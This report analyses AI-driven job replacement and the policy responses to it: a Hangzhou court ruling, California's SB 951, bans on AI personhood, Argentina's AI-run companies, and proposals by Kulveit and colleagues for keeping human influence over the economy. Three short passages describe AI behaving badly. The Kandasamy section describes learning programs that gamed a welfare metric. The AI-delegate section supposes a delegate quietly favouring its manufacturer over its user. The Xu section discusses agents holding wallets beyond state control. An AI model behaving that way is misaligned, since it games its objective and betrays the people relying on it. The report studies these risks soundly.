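A technology worker in Hangzhou, China, whom the court identified only as Zhou, lost his job after large language models took over his work. According to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), his employer offered him a lower-level post at a reduced salary of 15,000 yuan a month. When he refused, it dismissed him, citing restructuring, and offered 311,695 yuan in compensation, nearly 21 months' pay at the new salary. Zhou asked an arbitration panel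 for more and won. The company took the dispute to a district court in August 2025, lost, and appealed to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, where it lost again.

Chinese law lets an employer end a contract if a major change in objective circumstances has made it impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. The court rejected the company's argument that replacement by AI was such a change. OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) reports that the court found the company was not downsizing or in difficulty and could have continued to employ Zhou. BestHub's *Chinese Court Rules AI‑Driven Job Replacement Cannot Justify Dismissal*, a less reliable source, reports that the court also considered the demotion and pay cut an unreasonable offer, and that a Beijing case had the same outcome.

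The reasoning is sensible, within limits. A company chooses to buy software and can plan for the consequences, but it doesn't choose a flood or a new law that makes a job impossible. The court published the ruling on 28 April 2026 in a collection of "typical cases", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court issued judgment determining that companies cannot terminate employees* (2026). Chinese courts use such collections to guide later decisions.

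In a separate statement reported by Fortune (2026), the court said that companies cannot unilaterally lay off employees or cut their pay because of technological progress. The statement concerns unilateral action, so a company can still offer an employee retraining or a comparable post, or negotiate a departure. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, notes that Chinese law allows termination by mutual agreement and lists "major technological innovation" among the grounds for redundancies. It advises employers to consult staff about changing their contracts first. An employer that follows the redundancy procedure for a whole department may therefore succeed, even though Zhou's employer failed when it dismissed only him.

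Zhou received compensation but did not get his job back. BestHub says the court applied the "2N" standard, which is twice the normal severance of one month's pay for each year of service. Suppose software costing 2,000 yuan a month can replace an employee who earns 20,000 a month and has worked for five years. Lawful severance would be 100,000 yuan, and the penalty for unlawful dismissal would be 200,000. The company would save 18,000 a month, so it would recover the extra 100,000 in less than six months. The ruling gives such an employee a much better bargaining position, but a company willing to pay can still replace him.

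### What California requires employers to disclose

California already required 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. The rule applies to employers with at least 75 employees and to layoffs of 50 or more, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Under SB 951, which became law on 30 September 2026, if AI or other automation caused the layoff "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing jobs, the employer must say so in the notice and list the work it will automate. The state must publish summaries of the notices, with quarterly totals, and by 1 January 2028 must report to the legislature on AI's effects on hiring.

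The law does not restrict layoffs. A lender that replaces 60 of its 200 loan officers with software must describe the software's tasks in its notice, but may dismiss all 60. If it dismisses 45, it need not send a notice. Littler Mendelson's *California's 2026 AI Legislation Wave* (2026) predicts that these layoffs will attract more public attention, which might make some employers hesitate. SB 947's rules on dismissal by algorithm would not prevent the lender's layoffs either.

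Disclosure still has some value, because the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that policymakers lack reliable data on how far AI contributes to layoffs and hiring freezes. But the new notices may not be very reliable, since the employer decides what caused the layoff. An employer that fears bad publicity can blame weak demand, while one with falling sales may blame AI because investors might take that as a sign of efficiency.

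Earlier versions of the bill would have done more, according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). The original required 90 days' notice when automation eliminated 25 jobs or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. At employers with more than 100 workers, displaced staff would have had the first chance to bid for other positions. During the notice period, an employer could not have fired them without a substantiated reason. These provisions would have helped people move to another job within the company if one was available.

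The legislature also removed a clause that would have required employers to tell the state when they stopped hiring for certain positions because of AI. According to a June 2026 analysis by the California Legislature, employers would have had to name the type of AI and its supplier, justify its use and state whether they had created other positions instead. Without the clause, a lender that keeps all its loan officers but recruits no trainees has nothing to disclose, and the state will have to find other data for its report on hiring.

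### Jobs that end when someone retires

Attrition is the gradual loss of staff who retire or resign and are not replaced. It allows an employer to eliminate jobs while keeping a promise never to dismiss any current worker. If a port with 1,000 dockworkers makes this promise, replaces nobody, and loses 4% of its dockworkers each year, it will have about 665 after ten years and fewer than 500 after seventeen.

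West Coast dock contracts have repeatedly allowed employers to cut jobs through attrition. In 1973 the employers agreed not to reduce the registered workforce "except due to normal attrition". In 2002 they guaranteed all unionised dockworkers a job until retirement, but did not have to replace current clerks when they retired, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Shippers Hail Right to Modernize, But Gain Offset by Richer Pensions*. Zhou's case does not protect these jobs either, because a company that leaves a vacancy empty has not dismissed anyone.

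There is a reasonable case for letting jobs disappear this way. Current workers keep their incomes, and young people can train for other work before they have a mortgage and twenty years' experience in a declining trade. The case is weaker when many occupations stop recruiting at once, as the payroll data on young American workers suggest may be happening in jobs exposed to AI. Young people cannot choose another trade if employers in all the likely ones have made the same promise to their existing staff.

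Attrition doesn't necessarily weaken the bargaining power of the workers who remain, at least for a while. Full-time registered workers at West Coast ports earn an average of almost $233,000 a year, according to their employers, and a few thousand workers can still halt the coast's trade. They have this power only while the ports can't run without them, so a union can lose half its members and stay powerful until its last essential task is automated. This makes the East Coast's ban on full automation more important than its loose definition suggests.

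A rule protects people who have not yet been hired only if it applies to the position rather than the person in it. The East Coast's crane rule does this until 2030, and some state laws now do it too. *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies* (Khan and Bernhardt, 2025) reports that Illinois prohibits replacing mental health workers and community college lecturers with AI, and that Nevada has a similar law for mental health counsellors in schools. These laws keep the roles reserved after the current holders leave, but unless a law also sets a number of positions, a college can leave a retired lecturer's post vacant and put more students in the remaining lecturers' classes.

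## Proposals for an economy run largely by AI

The East Coast crane contract and the state laws that reserve teaching or counselling for people protect particular jobs in an economy that still needs people for most other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues consider what could preserve human influence if AI became cheaper and better than people at nearly all work. Their proposals would apply review requirements and reserved roles far more widely than today's laws do, but they doubt that such limits would hold for long.

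### What Kulveit and colleagues propose

Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, limit AI's autonomy in particular domains, and restrict its ownership of assets or participation in markets. They could also tax revenue from AI progressively and use the money to support the public and subsidise human participation in key sectors. Kulveit and colleagues hope that cultural norms would reinforce these rules by making people less willing to accept unaccountable AI.

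For a lender, this might mean that an officer must approve every large loan, software may not change the lending policy on its own, and no AI may own shares in the company. The lender would pay tax on automated lending and receive a subsidy for each application an officer assessed. The proposals are only a list and don't specify which decisions are critical or how high the tax should be.

The subsidy needed for each human assessment would rise as the software became cheaper. Suppose an officer assesses an application for $100 and software does it for $30. A subsidy of $70 would remove the lender's financial reason to prefer the software, so a fund of $100 million would pay for about 1.4 million human assessments. If the software's cost fell to $5, the subsidy would have to be $95, and the same fund would pay for only about 1.05 million. An advantage of a subsidy is that the lender gains by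 employing people, so it has no reason to hide their absence from a regulator. However, it may claim the subsidy for officers who only click "confirm".

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve "mostly as stopgaps", for two reasons. Limits often mean giving up something valuable, and the greater the loss, the more a company gains by evading them. They also work poorly if only some countries adopt them, because the others may become richer and more powerful. The authors still think stopgaps could be worth having while people look for something more durable.

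A government would need to know when its stopgaps were failing. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount it spends without supervision, and its share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital. The first would be hard to measure accurately, because a company whose director signs off on the AI's decisions would report them as human.

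### When breaking the rule is cheaper

A firm that cares only about money complies with a human participation requirement, rather than circumventing it, as long as *C* < *pF*, where *C* is what real human work costs the firm per decision, *p* is the chance that a regulator discovers that nobody did the work, and *F* is the penalty.

The basic penalty in California's law on dismissal by algorithm is $500. If a review takes a manager two hours at $60 an hour, it costs $120, so a firm that skips reviews breaks even when the regulator detects 24% of violations. If the regulator detects only 20%, a firm that skips 1,000 reviews saves $120,000 and pays about $100,000 in penalties.

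*C* can rise as the machine's advantage grows even if the manager's wage stays the same, because it also includes whatever the firm loses when a person is slower or less accurate. If the firm loses $130 per decision because customers go elsewhere rather than wait for the manager, *C* rises to $250.

| Cost of real human work per decision | Break-even detection rate with a $500 penalty | Break-even penalty if the regulator detects 10% |
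|---|---|---|
| $120 | 24% | $1,200 |
| $250 | 50% | $2,500 |
| $500 | 100% | $5,000 |
| $1,000 | No rate is high enough | $10,000 |

Once the cost exceeds $500, the firm saves money by breaking the rule openly and paying the penalty every time. The legislature can raise the penalty, but it would have to keep doing so as machines improved, and a penalty large enough to deter deliberate evasion may ruin a small firm that made an honest mistake. If the penalty were tied to what the firm saved, the legislature would at least not have to guess the amount.

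A firm can also reduce *p* at little cost, because an officer's click takes almost no time and leaves a signed record. An inspector who looks only for signatures will find no violation. Careless reviews are much harder to spot than an empty train cab, and inspectors would need evidence such as caseloads or whether reviewers catch planted errors.

The inequality leaves out reputation, conscience and the fear of prosecution, so many firms will comply even when it predicts they won't. It also assumes the review has no value to the firm. If the manager's review prevents mistakes that would have cost an average of $50 per decision, the net cost is $70 and the break-even detection rate is only 14%. As the software makes fewer mistakes, that benefit shrinks and the break-even rate rises back towards 24%, even if nothing else changes.

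### Bars on AI directors and owners

Several American states have considered allowing only people and human-run organizations to run companies and own property. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would void any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager of a company. It would also prevent AI systems from owning or holding title to property, including bank accounts and digital assets.

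The bill's sponsor, Representative Thaddeus Claggett, said that AI could not be "employees, or employers" either, according to WVXU's *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn among bills* (2026). But nothing in the text stops a company from giving an employee's work to software. The lender could dismiss all 200 loan officers and still comply, provided that its directors and managers were human. Claggett's main concern is liability. He wants to stop people from escaping responsibility by blaming the AI, according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025).

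The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists three committee hearings on the bill in October and November 2025, and testimony against it from TechNet, a technology industry group. The bill was still in committee in November 2026, when Claggett, who chairs the committee, said none of its eight AI bills was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*. Legislators had until mid-December to pass them.

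Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted laws that deny AI legal personhood, and Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). That essay, published in June, lists Tennessee's bill as pending, but AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it in April. Representative Adrielle Camuel is proposing a similar law in Kentucky, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

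The Regulatory Review essay objects that none of these laws expires or requires legislators to reconsider it as the science of AI consciousness develops. This criticism is reasonable for a bill like Ohio's, which also declares AI "nonsentient", but less persuasive for the rules on directors and property. A legislature may want people to own companies for economic reasons, whether or not AI is conscious, and a reserved role that lapsed after ten years would offer little protection against a gradual loss of influence.

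Argentina's government presents its company law reform as a way to let companies run without human employees. President Javier Milei announced these "non-human corporations" in June 2026. CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*, a Reuters analysis, reports that the bill would still require a human administrator to oversee operations. Administrators could let AI make decisions but would remain responsible for supervising the results. Human shareholders would be optional, but a person would have to answer for the company's debts, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). The plan was still a bill when Abel's *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* discussed it on 2 October 2026.

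The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that giving AI this much power could make companies less accountable. The Office of the President of Argentina replied in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026) that Harari had praised limited liability as one of humanity's most ingenious inventions. But limited liability normally caps shareholders' losses at what they invested, so they still have a reason to watch what the company does. A company without shareholders has no owners with that incentive. Making a person liable for its debts partly fills that gap.

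### How a nominee gets round the rules

A nominee is a person who formally holds a position or property that someone else controls. Suppose an AI runs a wholesale business that makes $2 million a year. The company pays a retired clerk $5,000 a year to be its director and sign whatever the AI prepares. He does the same for 39 other companies and earns $200,000 in total. All 40 companies have the human director the law requires, but he makes none of their decisions.

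The ban on AI property has the same weakness, because it would ensure that the property had a human owner without requiring the owner to control it. Ohio's bill would attribute an AI system's assets to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The clerk could be that person and own the warehouse, while the software decided what to store there and when to sell the building.

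Claggett's bill partly addresses this by making the owner or user of an AI system responsible for the harm it causes and treating inadequate supervision as possible negligence. Victims could also pursue a parent company that had deliberately underfunded a subsidiary or used layers of companies to avoid liability. If a wealthy investor is backing the clerk, these clauses may allow victims to recover money from her. They do less to make the clerk supervise the software if he owns little and nothing has yet gone wrong.

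A legislature could limit each person to five directorships, so the 40 companies would need eight directors. It could also require directors to carry insurance, since an insurer would have reason to ask what they do. Neither rule guarantees control. A more direct test, following the Amsterdam court's approach to Uber, would require the director to show what he examined, what he understood and which decisions he changed.

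Software might also control assets without a nominee. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) proposes that AI agents hold their own digital wallets on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single institution runs. Anyone who can generate a pair of cryptographic keys can receive and spend money there without showing identification. A state could declare that an agent owned nothing, but it could not easily take the money without the key. It could more easily restrict the agent by putting pressure on the banks, landlords and electricity companies that the agent had to pay.

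Xu wants AI agents to become "economic peers" of humans and regards their present dependence on people as a defect. A person must hold the legal identity, bank account or keys that an agent uses. Kulveit and colleagues would like to preserve this kind of dependence. Xu describes an architecture and its open research problems, so the proposal does not show that such an economy would work. However, it identifies where a ban on AI property would be hardest to enforce.

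### Human verification as the scarce input

People might keep an economic role without a mandate if companies needed them to check AI's output. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) develop a theoretical model of this possibility in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing improves, but the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because people have limited time and often have to wait to see how a decision turns out. Verification therefore becomes the scarce input that limits how much useful work AI can do.

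Suppose a law firm has 30 hours of lawyers' time a week for checking contracts, and each contract takes three hours to check. If AI drafts 20 contracts a week, the lawyers can check half of them. If drafting becomes so cheap that the firm produces 200 a week, they can check only 5%. The firm must then hire more lawyers, produce fewer contracts, or send most out unchecked.

Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to choose the last option, because customers and the public bear part of the harm. Suppose one unchecked contract in 1,000 causes a loss of $1 million, an average of $1,000 per contract, and a check that would prevent the loss takes three hours at $100 an hour. Checking is worthwhile for a firm that has to pay for the whole loss, but a firm that pays only a tenth would spend $300 to save an average of $100, so it will not check. They propose liability rules that make firms bear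 the risks they create, together with public investment in the tools and data that verification needs.

They also argue that the supply of good human reviewers will shrink. One cause, which they call the "Missing Junior Loop", is the loss of the entry-level work that trains future reviewers. The other is the "Codifier's Curse", in which experts record their knowledge as training data and so help build their replacements. Each expert may gain by doing this, even if the profession loses.

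The weakest assumption about the future of human work is that people will remain worth paying as verifiers. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checking another AI may share its blind spots, which is plausible when both learned from similar data. But human reviewers miss many errors too. If the lawyer in the example caught only a quarter of the bad contracts, her check would cost $300 and prevent an average loss of $250, so a fully liable firm would have no reason to employ her. Liability creates jobs for people only where they check more cost-effectively than the available machines, and a theoretical model cannot establish how long that will be true.

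### A bank laboratory's test for when not to automate

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), of the Spanish banking group Santander's AI Lab, argue in *When Not to Automate* that companies underestimate the long-term costs of removing people. For firms deciding whether to automate a role, they propose a protocol that scores the role from 0 to 1 on four risks. It applies the checks in order, and the first failure determines what happens to the role.

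| Check | The role fails if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Financial benefit | Automation brings a net benefit below 15% | Keep the person |
| Loss of unwritten knowledge | The score is 0.70 or more | Keep the person |
| Loss of resilience when AI fails | The score is 0.70 or more | Keep the person |
| Exposure to regulation | The score is 0.70 or more | AI acts and a person supervises |
| Loss of trust | The score is 0.70 or more | AI assists and a person decides |
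| Weighted average of the four risks | The score is 0.60 or more | AI acts and a person supervises |

A British loan-approval role scores about 0.85 for regulatory exposure, so software would decide and a person would supervise. An adviser in a bank branch scores about 0.90 for trust and would keep making the decisions, with AI's help. A conventional cost-benefit calculation would have automated both roles.

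The loan officer's place in this scheme depends heavily on the law. Two-fifths of the regulatory score comes from the number of bodies that audit the work, any requirement for human review, and past penalties. If deregulation lowered that component by half a point, the total would fall to 0.65 and the role would pass the check. The protocol could help a bank plan for review requirements, but it can hardly replace them.

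The protocol also gives little weight to jobs as such. The number of employees in a role and the effect on colleagues' morale make up 30% of the trust score, which makes up 15% of the final average, so together they can contribute at most 0.045 to that average. The protocol may later recommend automating a role that it protects today, because cheaper software would let more roles pass the first check and the protocol assumes that AI will become more reliable each year.

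Another part of the protocol adds up the effects of many separate decisions. It issues a warning when AI does at least 80% of the work in a process, measured by time, unless regulation requires a person at some point in the process. A single mandatory reviewer therefore prevents the warning, however little she does. The experience of Cigna's doctors suggests that a bank should check her work before relying on that exception.

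The authors applied the protocol to invented profiles of typical roles, not to a sample of real automation decisions followed over time. In three of four cases, the result stayed the same when they raised the threshold by at least 14%. This shows that the results do not depend on a tiny change in the threshold, but it does not show that 0.70 is the right threshold. The weights come from a consensus within the laboratory and are not official Santander policy. A useful test would be to score past automation projects and check whether the high-risk ones went wrong more often.

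### A welfare score for the whole economy

No bank can see the total effect of thousands of firms automating at once, so Kandasamy proposes that governments monitor it with a "Human Utility Factor", which multiplies scores for people's agency, wellbeing and economic stability. Governments would influence this factor by changing how much is automated, how much is redistributed and what share of people are employed. The formula gives a best level of automation for each country, and a level of redistribution below which no automation improves welfare.

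Kandasamy multiplies the scores for agency, wellbeing and stability so that a very poor result in one sharply lowers the overall score. But a large improvement in one can still offset a decline in another. If agency scores 0.5, wellbeing 0.4 and stability 0.6, the overall score is 0.12. If wellbeing then doubles to 0.8 while stability halves to 0.3, the overall score is still 0.12.

Kandasamy's simulations modelled policies resembling those of the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries. Simple programs built on the formula came close to the predicted level of automation, which mainly confirms that the calculation is consistent. Programs that learned by trial and error instead settled on a lot of automation and little redistribution, which satisfied the metric but defeated its purpose. Kandasamy sensibly concludes that a government must enforce a minimum level of redistribution separately.

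Nobody has tested the metric as a policy instrument. It would also be difficult to enforce against companies, because a national score doesn't show which of 10,000 employers caused a fall. A government could instead respond with a general tax or subsidy, which wouldn't require it to identify the employers responsible. Kandasamy suggests adding the thresholds to the EU's AI Act, but that law regulates individual systems, so the EU would first have to decide who must do what when a country crosses a threshold.

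### Richer rivals

A country that insists on human participation may fall behind countries that don't. If two economies start at the same size and grow by 2% and 5% a year, the faster one is nearly 80% larger after 20 years. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies could end up in the countries whose people have the least influence. Those countries could then pressure the rest through trade or military strength.

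Argentina's government makes this argument for its bill. According to osna.fm's *Argentina Plans Legal Framework for Humanless AI Companies*, minister Federico Sturzenegger said Europe risked losing its AI production if it kept its present rules. Yonathan Arbel, a law professor quoted by CNA, thinks Argentina could gain a "huge competitive advantage". A lawyer in Argentina had received more than a dozen inquiries, but the government said in July that no companies or investments were connected to the bill.

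How much a rule disadvantages a country depends on whether it makes the country poorer once or slows its growth every year. Requiring staff at supermarket checkouts may raise prices by a small, fixed amount, but requiring a person to approve every step of scientific research could delay each discovery and all those that build on it. A country could therefore afford to keep people in many local services while letting AI work freely in research.

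A country could also apply its rules to foreign firms that serve its residents. If Germany required a person to review every loan application refused to a German customer, a lender in Buenos Aires could not gain an advantage over one in Berlin by skipping the review. This works less well for exports, because a German manufacturer with high staffing costs still has to compete in Brazil with firms that the rules don't cover.

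An international agreement would also deal with exports, but governments, like firms, would be tempted to break the rules. The more a country could gain by automating secretly or leaving the agreement, the larger the penalty the others would have to threaten. They would also have to detect violations inside one another's companies, where people could sign off on AI decisions without reviewing them as easily as they can at home. Foreign competition is a strong objection to strict rules covering the whole economy, but a much weaker one to modest rules for services that people buy locally.

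### A heavier burden on the state

Kulveit and colleagues worry that redistribution makes people dependent on the state, and the same concern applies to rules requiring human participation. Both make government responsible for correcting the economy, while AI may be making government less responsive to citizens. A government could threaten to cut a critic's income or to abolish the job that the law requires her employer to keep.

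One answer is to spread the power to enforce the rules. Long Beach lets employees and customers sue over missing checkout staff, and the East Coast dockworkers can demand an audit and sometimes withhold their labour. They can enforce these rules even if officials lose interest. Workers still depend on the state, though less, because they need courts that will rule against a powerful company and a legislature that leaves the law in place.

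Strengthening democracy would help with that remaining dependence, and Kulveit and colleagues recommend making democratic processes faster and more representative. They are less sure about giving voters more direct control. If AI comes to shape what people read and believe, it will also influence any government that closely follows public opinion.

### Shared ownership and AI delegates

People could instead receive AI profits as owners. Suppose a public fund buys 30% of the country's AI companies and pays every adult a dividend of $12,000 a year. The companies can automate as much as they like, so they have no staffing rules to evade, and nobody has to do unnecessary work. Owners also have a legal claim to their income, which may be harder for a government to withdraw than a benefit.

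A dividend can replace people's income more easily than their influence over the economy. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people remain wealthy through capital or redistribution but make fewer and fewer economic decisions. Their wealth might not last, either. If AI companies outbid people for land and energy, a family that receives $24,000 in dividends could see its rent rise by $30,000. Kulveit and colleagues also cite work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz suggesting that people could become too weak to defend their property rights.

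Votes attached to the shares would give the public some control, if people used them. An adult with a tiny stake in 400 companies cannot study all their accounts, so she would probably leave the decisions to the fund's managers. If the managers followed an AI's advice, she would have a formal right to vote but little part in the decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates for people in this position. A delegate would represent one person's interests faithfully and work fast enough to keep up with other machines. It might read the accounts, vote that person's shares according to her priorities, object to a new regulation and negotiate with her landlord's software. She would be over the loop, which would avoid the delay that is the main drawback of human review.

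A person who lets an AI delegate vote for her would still have to find out whether it served her interests. If it votes on 4,000 resolutions a year and favours its manufacturer in 1% of them, and she examines 20 votes at random, there is about an 82% chance that she will see none of the biased ones. Independent auditors could examine far more votes on behalf of all its users, and the law could require the supplier to put users' interests ahead of its own. Wealthy people might also buy better delegates, as they now hire better lawyers, unless everyone had access to a good one. Kulveit and colleagues propose delegates as a direction for research and do not claim that anyone has yet built one trustworthy enough for this role.
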